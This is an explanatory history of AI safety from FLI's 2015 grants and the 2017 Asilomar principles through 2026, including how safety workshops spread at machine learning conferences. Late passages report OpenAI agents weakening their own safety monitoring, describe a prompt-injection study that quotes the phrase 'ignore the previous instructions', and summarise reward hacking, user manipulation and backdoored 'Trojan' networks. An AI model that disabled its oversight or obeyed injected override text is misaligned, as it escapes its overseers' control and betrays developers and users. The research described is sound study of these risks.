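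The grant winners disagreed about how to make AI safe. In the project summaries collected in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, one team proposed toy models and formal foundations in MIRI's style. The Swiss laboratory IDSIA dismissed proofs about self-modifying machines as "not proving much at all" and wanted to test machines under pressure as they learned from experience. Christiano proposed to study systems that act as a human operator would have wanted, without asking the operator each time. AAAI president Thomas Dietterich planned to study how a system could behave cautiously in situations its designers had not anticipated, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

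Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the grant round because it thought several promising proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Musk's contribution to the round was capped at $6 million, and FLI had to spend it evenly over three years, so it could not use the whole budget if it funded any one-year or two-year projects. Open Philanthropy also helped restructure some budgets and sent one of its advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to the review panel. Amodei argued for eleven proposals to reach the second round, of which ten did and four won grants.

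Open Philanthropy, the funder, also reported that several applicants considered withdrawing because FLI had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and the effort was hardly worth that amount. Some strong teams from leading institutions did withdraw. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why deep learning was under-represented among the winners, though it had not asked the teams for their reasons. Deep learning's later success made this a serious gap.

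### The 2017 review

Eighteen months after the projects began, the funder, Open Philanthropy, published its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). It reports FLI's figures of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in. The paper count is slightly more than one per project, halfway through mostly three-year grants. The workshop count is harder to interpret because it could include events where a grantee only gave one talk.

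The review is more useful for its judgements about what would have happened without the money:

| Group of projects | Number | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|---|
| Best for growing the field | 4 | Particularly likely to be beneficial |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Unlikely to have happened without the programme |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | At least some fairly likely to have happened anyway |
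| People and groups in effective altruism | 8 | Fairly likely to have done similar work anyway |
| Rationality training and a related summer programme | 2 | Likely to be valuable |

These groups cover at most 29 of the 37 projects. The nine in the second row are the only ones the reviewers explicitly judged to have probably depended on the grant. The reviewers also looked at the roughly eight projects that were below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well.

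The reviewers had become more worried about relabelling, in which researchers describe their proposal as AI safety and then continue with work they would have done anyway. The priorities document made this easy because it was so broad. Almost any research on reliable software counts as verification, and the breadth that let LeCun and Yudkowsky sign the same letter also let many existing projects qualify for the money. The grants were also small, often about $60,000 a year, which is less than the cost of one graduate student, so a professor was unlikely to change direction for one. Relabelling may still have done some good, because a researcher who has taken a safety grant has a reason to read about the subject and to treat a student's interest in it as normal, but this is a much smaller benefit than new research.

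Open Philanthropy's review was not independent of FLI. Dewey, who rated the projects, had helped FLI run the competition, and FLI's staff read the review before publication. Dewey also expressed low confidence in the ratings because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. Given those ties, the review's criticisms are probably more reliable than its praise.

### Had AI researchers ignored safety before 2015?

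FLI says the conference changed minds. According to *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (Conn, 2015), relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand, and by the end "essentially everyone had signed the open letter".

The first half of the claim depends on what "safety" means. FLI was right if it means keeping machines far more capable than humans under control. MIRI estimated in *An Astounding Year* (2015) that fewer than five people worked on this full-time in mid-2014. But if it means making AI systems behave reliably, the priorities document's own references contradict the claim. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Etzioni argued that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way to make them safe, and both signed the letter in 2015. Other researchers had published on inferring goals from behaviour by 2000 and on verifying neural networks by 2006. The AAAI panel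 of 2008–09 had also discussed the long-term question.

Of the 79 people named under the group photograph, 64 appear in *AI Magazine*'s list of the open letter's earliest signatories. Richard Sutton, who gave one of the opening talks, and the economist Robin Hanson, a panelist, are not on the list, although they may have signed later. At least 18 of the 79 already agreed with the letter, having worked for or helped to found FLI, MIRI, CSER or Bostrom's institute. Horvitz, Selman and Russell had also taken an interest in the subject before they helped to plan the meeting. The conference can have changed the minds of only some of the remaining guests, and it is impossible to say how many because nobody surveyed them on arrival.

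### How good is the evidence for each effect?

There is fairly good evidence that the conference made AI safety a more legitimate subject. MIRI's Nate Soares wrote in *An Astounding Year* that he had arrived "expecting to field objections" and met a rapidly forming consensus. MIRI was about to start a fundraiser when it published this, so it had an interest in reporting good news. Open Philanthropy, which had less to gain, reported that the meeting drew prominent people with no earlier record of interest in AI safety and seemed to make many of them take it more seriously. They had certainly changed what they would say in public. A few sitting presidents of AI societies had signed a document that discusses superintelligence, and younger researchers could cite it.

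Some of the other signs of legitimacy that MIRI lists are weaker. One is AAAI's first workshop on AI and ethics, which took place later that January. Its organisers must have planned it before the conference, so it is better evidence that interest was already growing than of the conference's influence.

There is strong evidence that the conference affected the timing and form of Musk's gift. He attended, announced the donation within days and gave the researchers' agreement as his reason. It is less clear that he would have given nothing without the conference, since he was already an adviser to CSER and had publicly warned about AI in 2014. Without the conference, the money might have gone to a few organisations he already knew instead of funding an open competition that mainstream academics could enter.

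The claim about government research is plausible for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic computer science, but speculative for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. An NSF programme director contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell then argued for including language like FLI's in a call for proposals on systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy bases this account on its understanding rather than on documents, but it identifies the people and the steps. It also suggests that a DARPA programme on explainable AI "may be related" to the publicity, but says it has no specific information about a causal link.

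The evidence that the conference brought in new researchers is only moderate. The grants reached professors with no earlier connection to MIRI or Oxford, such as Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, but the review does not report how many stayed with the subject. MIRI expected the conference to create interest, so it set up its six introductory workshops and a fellows programme that summer, and by July two new researchers had agreed to join. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the grant would make Bostrom's institute at Oxford the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. Most of the traceable growth in people seems to have been in existing groups like these. The best example of growth outside them is Jacob Steinhardt's safety workshop at a major machine learning conference in 2016, which the grants supported.

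The evidence that the conference led to OpenAI is weak. Musk and Sutskever were both in San Juan, and OpenAI's founders announced it eleven months later, but Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the other leading founders, are not in the photograph. Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI essentially came from a discussion with Google co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "speciesist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its original purpose, so he stood to benefit from a story about noble motives. The court later dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Still, fear of Google's lead fits the other accounts of Musk's reasons, and it would have existed without the conference.

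### Books, warnings and deep learning

By mid-2015 Musk, Altman and Bill Gates were all recommending Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. When Gates said he was worried about superintelligence, he cited Musk rather than FLI's letter. Stephen Hawking had also warned about AI in 2014. These warnings reached far more people than a private meeting could, but they probably did less to persuade AI researchers, who had little reason to defer to a physicist or a businessman about their own field and often found the coverage irritating. Russell and colleagues felt the need to deny that their agenda was "anti-AI".

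Progress in deep learning is a stronger rival explanation. It gave researchers reason, from their own work, to think that capable machines might come sooner than they had assumed. It also brought people and money into machine learning. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, reports that almost 4,000 people attended the conference in December 2015, nearly double the number in 2014. With that many newcomers, some would have become interested in safety even without the San Juan conference.

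These causes also had some of their effect through the conference. The book gave the organisers a subject to discuss, and progress in AI made busy people willing to discuss it. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre, welcomed the letter and the grants as recognition for research it had been promoting for years. Because the causes acted together, it would be a mistake to credit each one separately.

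Without the meeting, funders would probably still have supported academic safety research, perhaps a year or two later. Stanford had accepted Horvitz's hundred-year study in 2014, and Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority in March 2015, although its staff had attended the Puerto Rico conference by then. A joint statement from the field's leaders would have been harder to get without the meeting, because somebody had to draft a text they could all accept and persuade the first of them to sign.

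FLI estimated that its next AI conference would cost at least $150,000. If the Puerto Rico conference cost about the same, raising the chance of Musk's $10 million donation by two percentage points would have justified the expense, assuming the research he funded was worth the money.

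## How were the 2017 Asilomar principles agreed, and were they followed?

FLI's second AI conference, Beneficial AI, ran from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on containment rules in 1975. The Puerto Rico letter had called for research, but this time the organisers wanted to find out whether people in AI shared a view of how to develop the technology, and to publish it if they did.

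Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, names just over 150 participants. Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, probably by mistake. Hassabis, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky returned, and the organisers added people with other concerns, such as Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Sam Altman as president of Y Combinator, a startup investor, and Dario Amodei as a research scientist at OpenAI, though within five years the two were running rival AI companies.

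The programme covered the same four themes as in Puerto Rico. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), an attendee's account, suggests that the mixture worked because guests could tell their friends they were going to hear about automation, and had listened to Musk on superintelligence only because they were already there.

One popular talk was about "breaking the taboo" on safety research. The speaker described a postdoc who hid an interest in the subject from a professor, then learned that the professor had been hiding the same interest from everyone else. The blogger thought the conference had created common knowledge that everyone valued this research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

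### From a long list to 23 principles

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers began drafting the principles before the conference. They read existing reports on AI's opportunities and threats, compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage the technology, and condensed it by looking for overlaps. They then surveyed invitees, who suggested changes and new principles, and revised the list heavily.

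At Asilomar, small groups revised the draft further, improving some principles, adding several, and sometimes writing competing versions of the same principle. The *Slate Star Codex* blogger, who thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes", sat at a table where a Harvard philosophy professor calmly explained the moral issue behind each suggestion, while people at other tables rolled their eyes or nearly came to blows.

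Finally, the organisers surveyed all the participants on every version and kept only those that at least 90% supported. That left 23 principles. FLI's account of the process omits the rejected versions and the level of support for each principle, so outsiders can't see what the participants disagreed about.

The list has three parts. The five principles under "Research Issues" concern how researchers, funders and companies should behave. The thirteen under "Ethics and Values" cover topics such as privacy, explanations for court decisions, and shared prosperity. The most important of these for AI safety is Value Alignment, the principle that designers should ensure that the goals of highly autonomous systems "align with human values throughout their operation". The last five, under "Longer-term Issues", deal with much more capable machines. One mentions "catastrophic or existential risks"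 and another superintelligence. The Puerto Rico letter had mentioned neither, so in two years FLI had moved its most contentious subject from an attached document into the text that people signed.

### What the 90% rule did to the wording

If all 150 or so participants answered the final survey, any 16 of them could block a version. The organisers therefore needed wording that people with very different views could accept.

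The Capability Caution principle states that, since there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, endorsed it, reasoning in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that a scientist should avoid unjustified assumptions about anything. But the principle also bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman general intelligence was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI.

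The wording discourages confidence that AI will stop at some level, but not confidence that it will go far beyond that level. Roman Yampolskiy, another signatory, took it as a reason to assume that AI "will become maximally capable" and to prepare for that. Gizmodo, a technology news site, said the principle meant never underestimating artificial superintelligence. Read literally, the principle only calls for people to admit that they don't know how capable AI will become.

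The Risks principle is that planning for AI risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact usually means the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who signed the principles, gave the example of a worldwide catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001%. If it killed all eight billion people now alive, the expected toll would be 80 deaths. Someone who put the probability at 10% would get 800 million. Two people could therefore endorse the principle while their estimates of the expected toll differed by a factor of ten million. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), Lin worried that an enormous harm could dominate the calculation even when its probability was tiny.

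Weld felt "a little bit torn" about signing. Some of the proposed principles seemed to Weld much more important than others, but the list did not rank them. Weld also noted that many would be just as true of biotechnology or pesticides.

High support for each principle also doesn't imply high support for the whole list. If every participant had rejected two of the 23 principles, with the rejections spread evenly, each principle would still have had about 91% support, but nobody would have agreed with the whole list. There is no sign that opinion at Asilomar was split this way, but the 90% figure doesn't rule it out.

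### Signatures, resolutions and later principles

More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by 31 January 2017, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). Soon afterwards, Gizmodo reported nearly 2,300 signatories, including 880 AI or robotics researchers. A California resolution of June 2023 gives 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others, a total of 5,720. The Future of Life Institute has displayed the same total since, so the list seems to have stopped growing.

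California's legislature considered endorsing the principles twice. In 2018, Kevin Kiley, a Republican Assembly member, introduced a resolution with dozens of co-sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018) records that the Senate adopted it by 39 votes to 0 on 30 August, two months after the Assembly. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called this "legislation", but the resolution only expressed support and imposed no duties.

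The second attempt failed. The Assembly approved a nearly identical resolution by 74 votes to 0 in August 2023, but it stalled in a Senate committee, as CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) shows. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023) lists no organisation as registered in support or opposition. A company that expected the resolution to burden it would have had a reason to object. The committee's analyst also said the measure did not specifically address the threat of extinction, which AI scientists and executives had warned about that May, although one of the 23 principles mentions existential risks.

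Many other organisations were writing principles at the time. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Can AI Be Virtuous?* (2020), Jessica Fjeld, who led a study of such documents, recalls that they were "coming out hot and heavy" and converged on common themes. Blue and Hogan credit the Asilomar list with helping to set the agenda for the later ones. This is plausible because the list was early and well known, but FLI had built it from earlier reports. Lin called the list "something like a meta-analysis" of proposals from groups such as Stanford, the White House and the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Later drafters could read the same reports and would probably have reached many of the same themes without FLI.

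The Asilomar name still has some appeal. In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. The conference's secretariat then adopted new principles based on their discussions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026).

### The 2023 letter calling for a pause

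*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) on 22 March 2023, quotes the Importance principle, which asks people to plan for advanced AI and manage it "with commensurate care and resources". The signatories objected that "this level of planning and management is not happening". They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

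The principle let FLI argue that the field had already agreed to be careful and was failing to do so. It was less useful as a legal argument. The signatories instead cited the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, to support their demand for systems that are safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

The letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but the labs did not pause. FLI's Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives were caught in a "race to the bottom", and that he had not expected the letter to stop them. A year after the letter, Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) still described the race as out of control and unregulated.

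The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* cites the 1975 conference as a precedent. Blue and Hogan point out that the biologists paused before they met, while FLI held its meeting first and asked for a pause six years later. The biologists had also paused their own research, whereas FLI trained no large models and was asking other organisations to stop.

### The 2019 sequel

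FLI returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019 for a conference called Beneficial AGI. The *Slate Star Codex* blogger had noted that most guests at the 2017 meeting were American or European and had few contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. The 2019 conference addressed this weakness. *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) lists speakers from Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Chinese company Tencent, and Russia's Higher School of Economics.

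The organisers had used surveys to find agreement in 2017, but in 2019 they used one to find the questions that divided participants most, and held a panel on each. Speakers debated whether to build superintelligence at all, who or what should be in control, what should happen to humans, and whether it would be better for AGI to be conscious. On the last morning, participants voted electronically to rank a list of action items. Gronlund's account doesn't include the ranking or a joint statement.

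That is probably the main reason the meeting had less visible effect. It produced no text to sign, quote or put before a legislature, and no answer to those questions was likely to win 90% support. One more meeting also stood out less, because many groups and conferences on safe AI had appeared in the previous few years, a change the organisers welcomed. The debates may have been more useful to the participants than another list of principles, but their effects are much harder to trace.

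### Five principles and the record to 2026

The **Research Funding** principle asks that investments in AI be accompanied by funding for research on beneficial uses. FLI had been making such grants since 2015, and the leading companies now pay for safety research too. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), for example, van der Weij and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and two research groups study why traits spread during training. The industry has complied, but the principle sets no proportion, so almost any budget would have satisfied it. Anthropic offered about $81 billion of shares when it went public, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), and the principle doesn't specify whether 1% of such a sum would be enough for safety research, or 30%.

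The Race Avoidance principle asks developers to "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". For most of the decade they did little of this, and in its 2023 letter the Future of Life Institute (FLI) described an "out-of-control race". Lin had expected difficulty from the start. Doctors and lawyers have required training, licences and codes of ethics, but anyone who can write code can work on AI, so no single profession can be held to a standard. By August 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for the option of a slowdown, according to the web page for the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which also lists recent issues.

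Laboratories have only just begun to discuss limits in public. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

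Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures on that measure and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.

This is the closest the companies have come to what the principle asked for, though they have not yet agreed on a measure or a limit. The choice of measure matters because outsiders could see a company exceed a numerical limit, whereas "corner-cutting" is a matter of opinion. Altman attended the Asilomar conference, but the proposal came nearly ten years later and was more likely prompted by the progress of AI in 2026.

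The AI Arms Race principle reads in full, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Weld shared the hope but complained that the principle had no "operational form". Each side in an arms race can claim that it is only making its weapons more accurate while the other side races.

Governments are now negotiating rules on autonomous weapons while continuing to arm themselves with them. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Nine days after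 the agreement in Geneva, an internal Pentagon memo set a target of October 2027 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work, DefenseScoop reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026).

The UN discussions began before the Asilomar conference, so the principle did not start them. The Future of Life Institute's later campaigning may have helped more. In 2018 it published a pledge saying that humans should never delegate the decision to take a life to a machine. The institute lists 5,218 signatures on the pledge. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a binding treaty to begin that November.

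**Recursive Self-Improvement.** This is one of only three of the 23 principles that use the word "must". Systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The word "designed" leaves a loophole, because a company could deny that it had designed a system for recursive self-improvement even if the result was much the same. For example, companies build general-purpose coding agents, then use them to write most of their own software and to help develop the next model.

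Companies have control measures, but they are probably not strict. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). Some obligations now have legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The state legislature had endorsed the principles in 2018, but that endorsement imposed no obligations, so a separate law was needed.

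Under the Common Good principle, developers should build superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ideals and "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". Lin thought this might be the most ambitious principle, because people would first have to work out which ideals they share. Compliance is also hard to test before superintelligence exists. Most of the leading developers are companies that answer to investors, which is in tension with the principle, but a company can make money from a technology that benefits everyone.

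FLI no longer seems willing to rely on developers' intentions. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement has 134,015 signatures, more than twenty times as many as the Asilomar principles have.

### Citing a norm and obeying it

A norm constrains people if it leads them to give up something they wanted to do, or if they face consequences for breaking it. Legislators have cited the Asilomar principles, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has cited them in its own campaigns. FLI's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), for instance, presents them to the United Nations as one of the earliest tools for governing AI. But none of these citations involved a laboratory cancelling or delaying a project because of a principle.

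Lin told Gizmodo that norms could work without legal penalties, and gave landmines as an example. The United States had not signed the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but was abiding by it because breaking such a strong norm would have hurt the country politically and economically. Breaches of most of the Asilomar principles are harder to identify, because people can usually agree on whether an army has laid a mine but not on whether a company has planned with "commensurate care".

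The organisers can reply that they never meant the principles to work like a treaty. In their January 2017 newsletter, they said they hoped to provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". Anthony Aguirre, an FLI founder, defended the vagueness of the phrase "beneficial intelligence", telling Gizmodo, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways". He mainly wanted developers to think about the consequences of their work. In *Susan Schneider Interview* (Conn, 2017), the philosopher Susan Schneider said she expected some organisations and governments to ignore the call for transparency and cooperation, but still thought it important to set out guidelines.

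By that standard the project did fairly well. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published long interviews in which signatories such as Weld and Lin criticised the principles in detail, and it invited readers to disagree too. The defence fits less well with the 2023 letter, in which FLI treated one of the principles as an existing agreement that the laboratories were failing to honour. If the text was only meant to start a discussion, the laboratories had not promised anything. One can at least tell whether a company has complied with FLI's more recent demands, for a pause and then for a ban.

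## How did safety become a regular subject at machine learning conferences?

FLI tried to influence AI research by inviting leading figures to its own meetings, but most researchers never went to one. They present their work at large academic conferences. Two of the most important are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, called NIPS until 2018) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Papers published there count heavily in hiring, so a subject with no place at these conferences is a risky choice for a doctoral student.

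In the main programme, referees assess finished papers and reject roughly three-quarters of them. Each conference also runs one-day workshops on special topics, which its organisers choose from proposals. ICML asks for a two-page proposal and gives successful applicants a room, microphones, poster tape and five free registrations. Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues write in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* that workshop papers do not appear in the conference's proceedings, so authors can show unfinished work there and usually publish it elsewhere later.

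A workshop lets a conference test interest in a subject without committing much to it. If few people submit papers, the conference has only given up a room for a day, and if many do, the organisers can cite the numbers in their next proposal. Workshops also help young researchers. A student can have a workshop paper on a CV within months, and a student who helps run the event has a reason to invite senior people to speak.

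### From ethics to reliability

Safety first came up at these conferences as part of ethics. At a January 2015 workshop held by the AI society AAAI, researchers from MIRI and Oxford presented "Corrigibility", a paper on designing machines that let people correct them or switch them off. NIPS held a symposium on machine learning's effects on society that December.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, took a more technical approach. He and five colleagues ran "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at ICML in June 2016, with support from FLI's grants. Two of the colleagues, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked at MIRI. The other three were academics, including AAAI's president, Thomas Dietterich.

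| Date | Event | Conference | Organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | AI and Ethics | AAAI, Austin | Toby Walsh |
| December 2015 | Algorithms Among Us (symposium) | NIPS, Montreal | Michael Osborne, Murray Shanahan, Adrian Weller |
| June 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | ICML, New York | Steinhardt, Critch, Dietterich, Percy Liang, Taylor, Weller |
| December 2016 | Same title | NIPS, Barcelona | Steinhardt, David Duvenaud, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Liang, Weller |
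| August 2017 | Same title | ICML, Sydney | Weller, Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli, Steinhardt |
| December 2017 | Aligned Artificial Intelligence | NIPS, Long Beach | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and others |
| May 2019 | Safe Machine Learning | ICLR, New Orleans | Victoria Krakovna and others |
| June 2019 | Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning | ICML, Long Beach | Sharon Li, Dietterich, Dan Hendrycks and others |
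| December 2022 | Machine Learning Safety | NeurIPS, online | Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, Krakovna, Dawn Song, Steinhardt |

Few of the organisers published figures. CSER, the Cambridge centre that co-sponsored the Barcelona workshop, reports 29 papers for it in *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*. The 2019 workshop at ICLR, a third leading conference, accepted 35. ICLR's current workshop programme began that year, according to *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals* by Araujo, Dieng and colleagues.

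Much also depended on a few people. Steinhardt helped run five of the nine events in the table. Open Philanthropy's 2017 review called his New York workshop beneficial for building the field, though he was one of the funder's technical advisers.

Related subjects had their own meetings. ICML 2016 also included a workshop on explaining the decisions of machine learning models, and in 2018 AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery started an annual refereed conference on AI, ethics and society.

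### Old worries in new terms

The call for papers for the New York workshop, *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), has nothing about superintelligence or extinction. Its examples are self-driving cars and surgical assistants, and the organisers grouped their questions under three headings:

- Robustness meant coping with strange or hostile inputs, and acting conservatively when failure would be costly.
- Adaptation meant noticing that the world had changed, even when the new data had nothing in common with the training data.
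- Monitoring meant giving people ways to judge whether a large system was still working well, and to intervene if it was not.

Some of these questions were familiar from the earlier safety literature. Under adaptation, the organisers asked how an agent should act when it is uncertain about the loss function, the formula that scores its errors. Five years earlier, at the AGI conference, Daniel Dewey had proposed agents that are uncertain about what to value. The monitoring questions overlapped with corrigibility. But a computer vision specialist could work on any of these questions without a view on whether machines would one day outsmart people.

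Two days before the workshop, Steinhardt and five co-authors, among them Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, released "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which became the standard reference for the restated subject. "Concrete Problems" describes five ways an imagined cleaning robot could go wrong. It might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (side effects), or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it (reward hacking). It might need more checking than its owner has time for (scalable oversight), try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or apply habits learned in an office to a factory floor (distributional shift). Each problem can be studied in a small simulation, so a student could start work on one within a week.

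The vocabulary spread to other research communities. When Weller sent out the final call for the 2017 workshop, someone forwarded it to a mailing list for specialists in imprecise probability, noting that the robustness aspects might interest them.

Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) describes reward hacking in machine learning terms, as a system finding adversarial examples for its own reward function. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to fool a model. The report also cautions that solutions to near-term problems might not be general enough to help with the long-term ones.

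A paper from that workshop by David Krueger and colleagues shows how the restatement could make a safety concern testable. People had long worried that an AI might manipulate its users. Krueger's team considered a system that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts what people will click. The system can raise its score by learning to predict better, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. In machine learning terms, the second route is a distributional shift that the system itself causes. The team could then build small environments and test which training methods led systems to cause this shift.

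Hendrycks and four others organised the ML Safety workshop on 9 December 2022 under the four headings already used in *Unsolved problems in ML safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2022): robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. The organisers' announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, included several older worries about AI in barely changed form. Under alignment, it asked for work on stopping agents from pursuing unintended instrumental subgoals, which was Steve Omohundro's argument from 2008. Under monitoring, it listed research on Trojans, networks that suddenly change their behaviour when some unknown condition is met, which is close to the older fear that an AI might behave well only until it has a chance to misbehave.

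The organisers also offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that discussed how their work related to catastrophic or existential risk.

One of the winning papers, by Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro, was among the first studies of prompt injection. A developer who builds a product on a language model writes instructions for it, and the program then adds the user's text to those instructions. Perez and Ribeiro showed that a user could type something like "ignore the previous instructions" and make GPT-3 pursue a different goal or reveal the developer's instructions. Prompt injection was a curiosity when models only produced text, but it is a serious security problem now that agents read web pages and emails written by strangers and can act on them.

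### A crowded subject

By 2024 machine learning conferences were holding several safety workshops a year. ICML had one on the next generation of AI safety and another on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a network performs internally. NeurIPS had workshops on safe generative AI and on pluralistic alignment, the problem of fitting AI to people whose values differ. An events list, the *Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker*, includes workshops on both mechanistic interpretability and pluralistic alignment at ICML in 2026.

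Getting a workshop accepted at NeurIPS has become much harder. The conference accepted 63 of 106 proposals in 2022, or 59% (NeurIPS, 2022). For December 2026 it accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, or 22%, across Sydney, Paris and Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026). Only two of the 102 titles contain the word "safety", and one of those is about children. About ten others cover related questions, such as who verifies AI agents, whether language models can be trusted to grade each other, and how to make interpretability a rigorous science.

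ICML's chairs give "AI Safety" as an example of a topic too broad to propose. They advise that it may interest many people but "will not likely distinguish your proposal from other proposals", and suggest a narrower topic, such as representing uncertainty under distribution shifts. The broad term is now too common to stand out, but ten years earlier Steinhardt's team chose narrow terms like these partly because the broad one would have put people off.

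AAAI's 2026 conference had a special track for refereed papers on AI alignment. Reviewers used a different rubric for it than for the main track.

### Did the workshops lead or follow?

Proposals for the 2016 ICML workshops were due on 12 February, and Steinhardt sent out the call for papers on 5 April, eleven weeks before "Concrete Problems" appeared. The workshop was therefore not a response to the paper, and it cannot have inspired the paper, which came out before the workshop met. The most likely explanation is that the same small group of people produced both, and would have produced the paper without the workshop.

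Research on robustness predated the safety workshops. Researchers described adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013, and by 2016 many people were studying them for reasons unrelated to AI risk. The workshops placed this work alongside AI safety research and sometimes gave it a new justification.

The main programme took up alignment almost as early as the workshops did. NIPS accepted a paper by Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues for its 2016 conference, on a robot that helps a person whose goals it has to learn. They had submitted it before the New York workshop took place. In 2017 NIPS accepted a paper by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind on training systems by having people compare examples of the systems' behaviour, a method that companies later used to turn language models into chatbots. Both companies had people working on safety by the end of 2016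 who could have submitted to the main programme without any workshop.

By the 2022 workshop, the main programme already had enough safety papers to fill a newsletter. *MLSN 3 NeurIPS Safety Paper Roundup* covers those from the previous conference, and its author meant it to be "palatable to the broader machine learning research community".

The largest increase came later still, mostly because of language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nine days before the ML Safety workshop met. After that, researchers could see for themselves that reliability mattered, because a widely used system would invent facts or follow a stranger's instructions. Part of the growth in safety workshops since then reflects growth across the field, as proposals to NeurIPS on all subjects have more than quadrupled.

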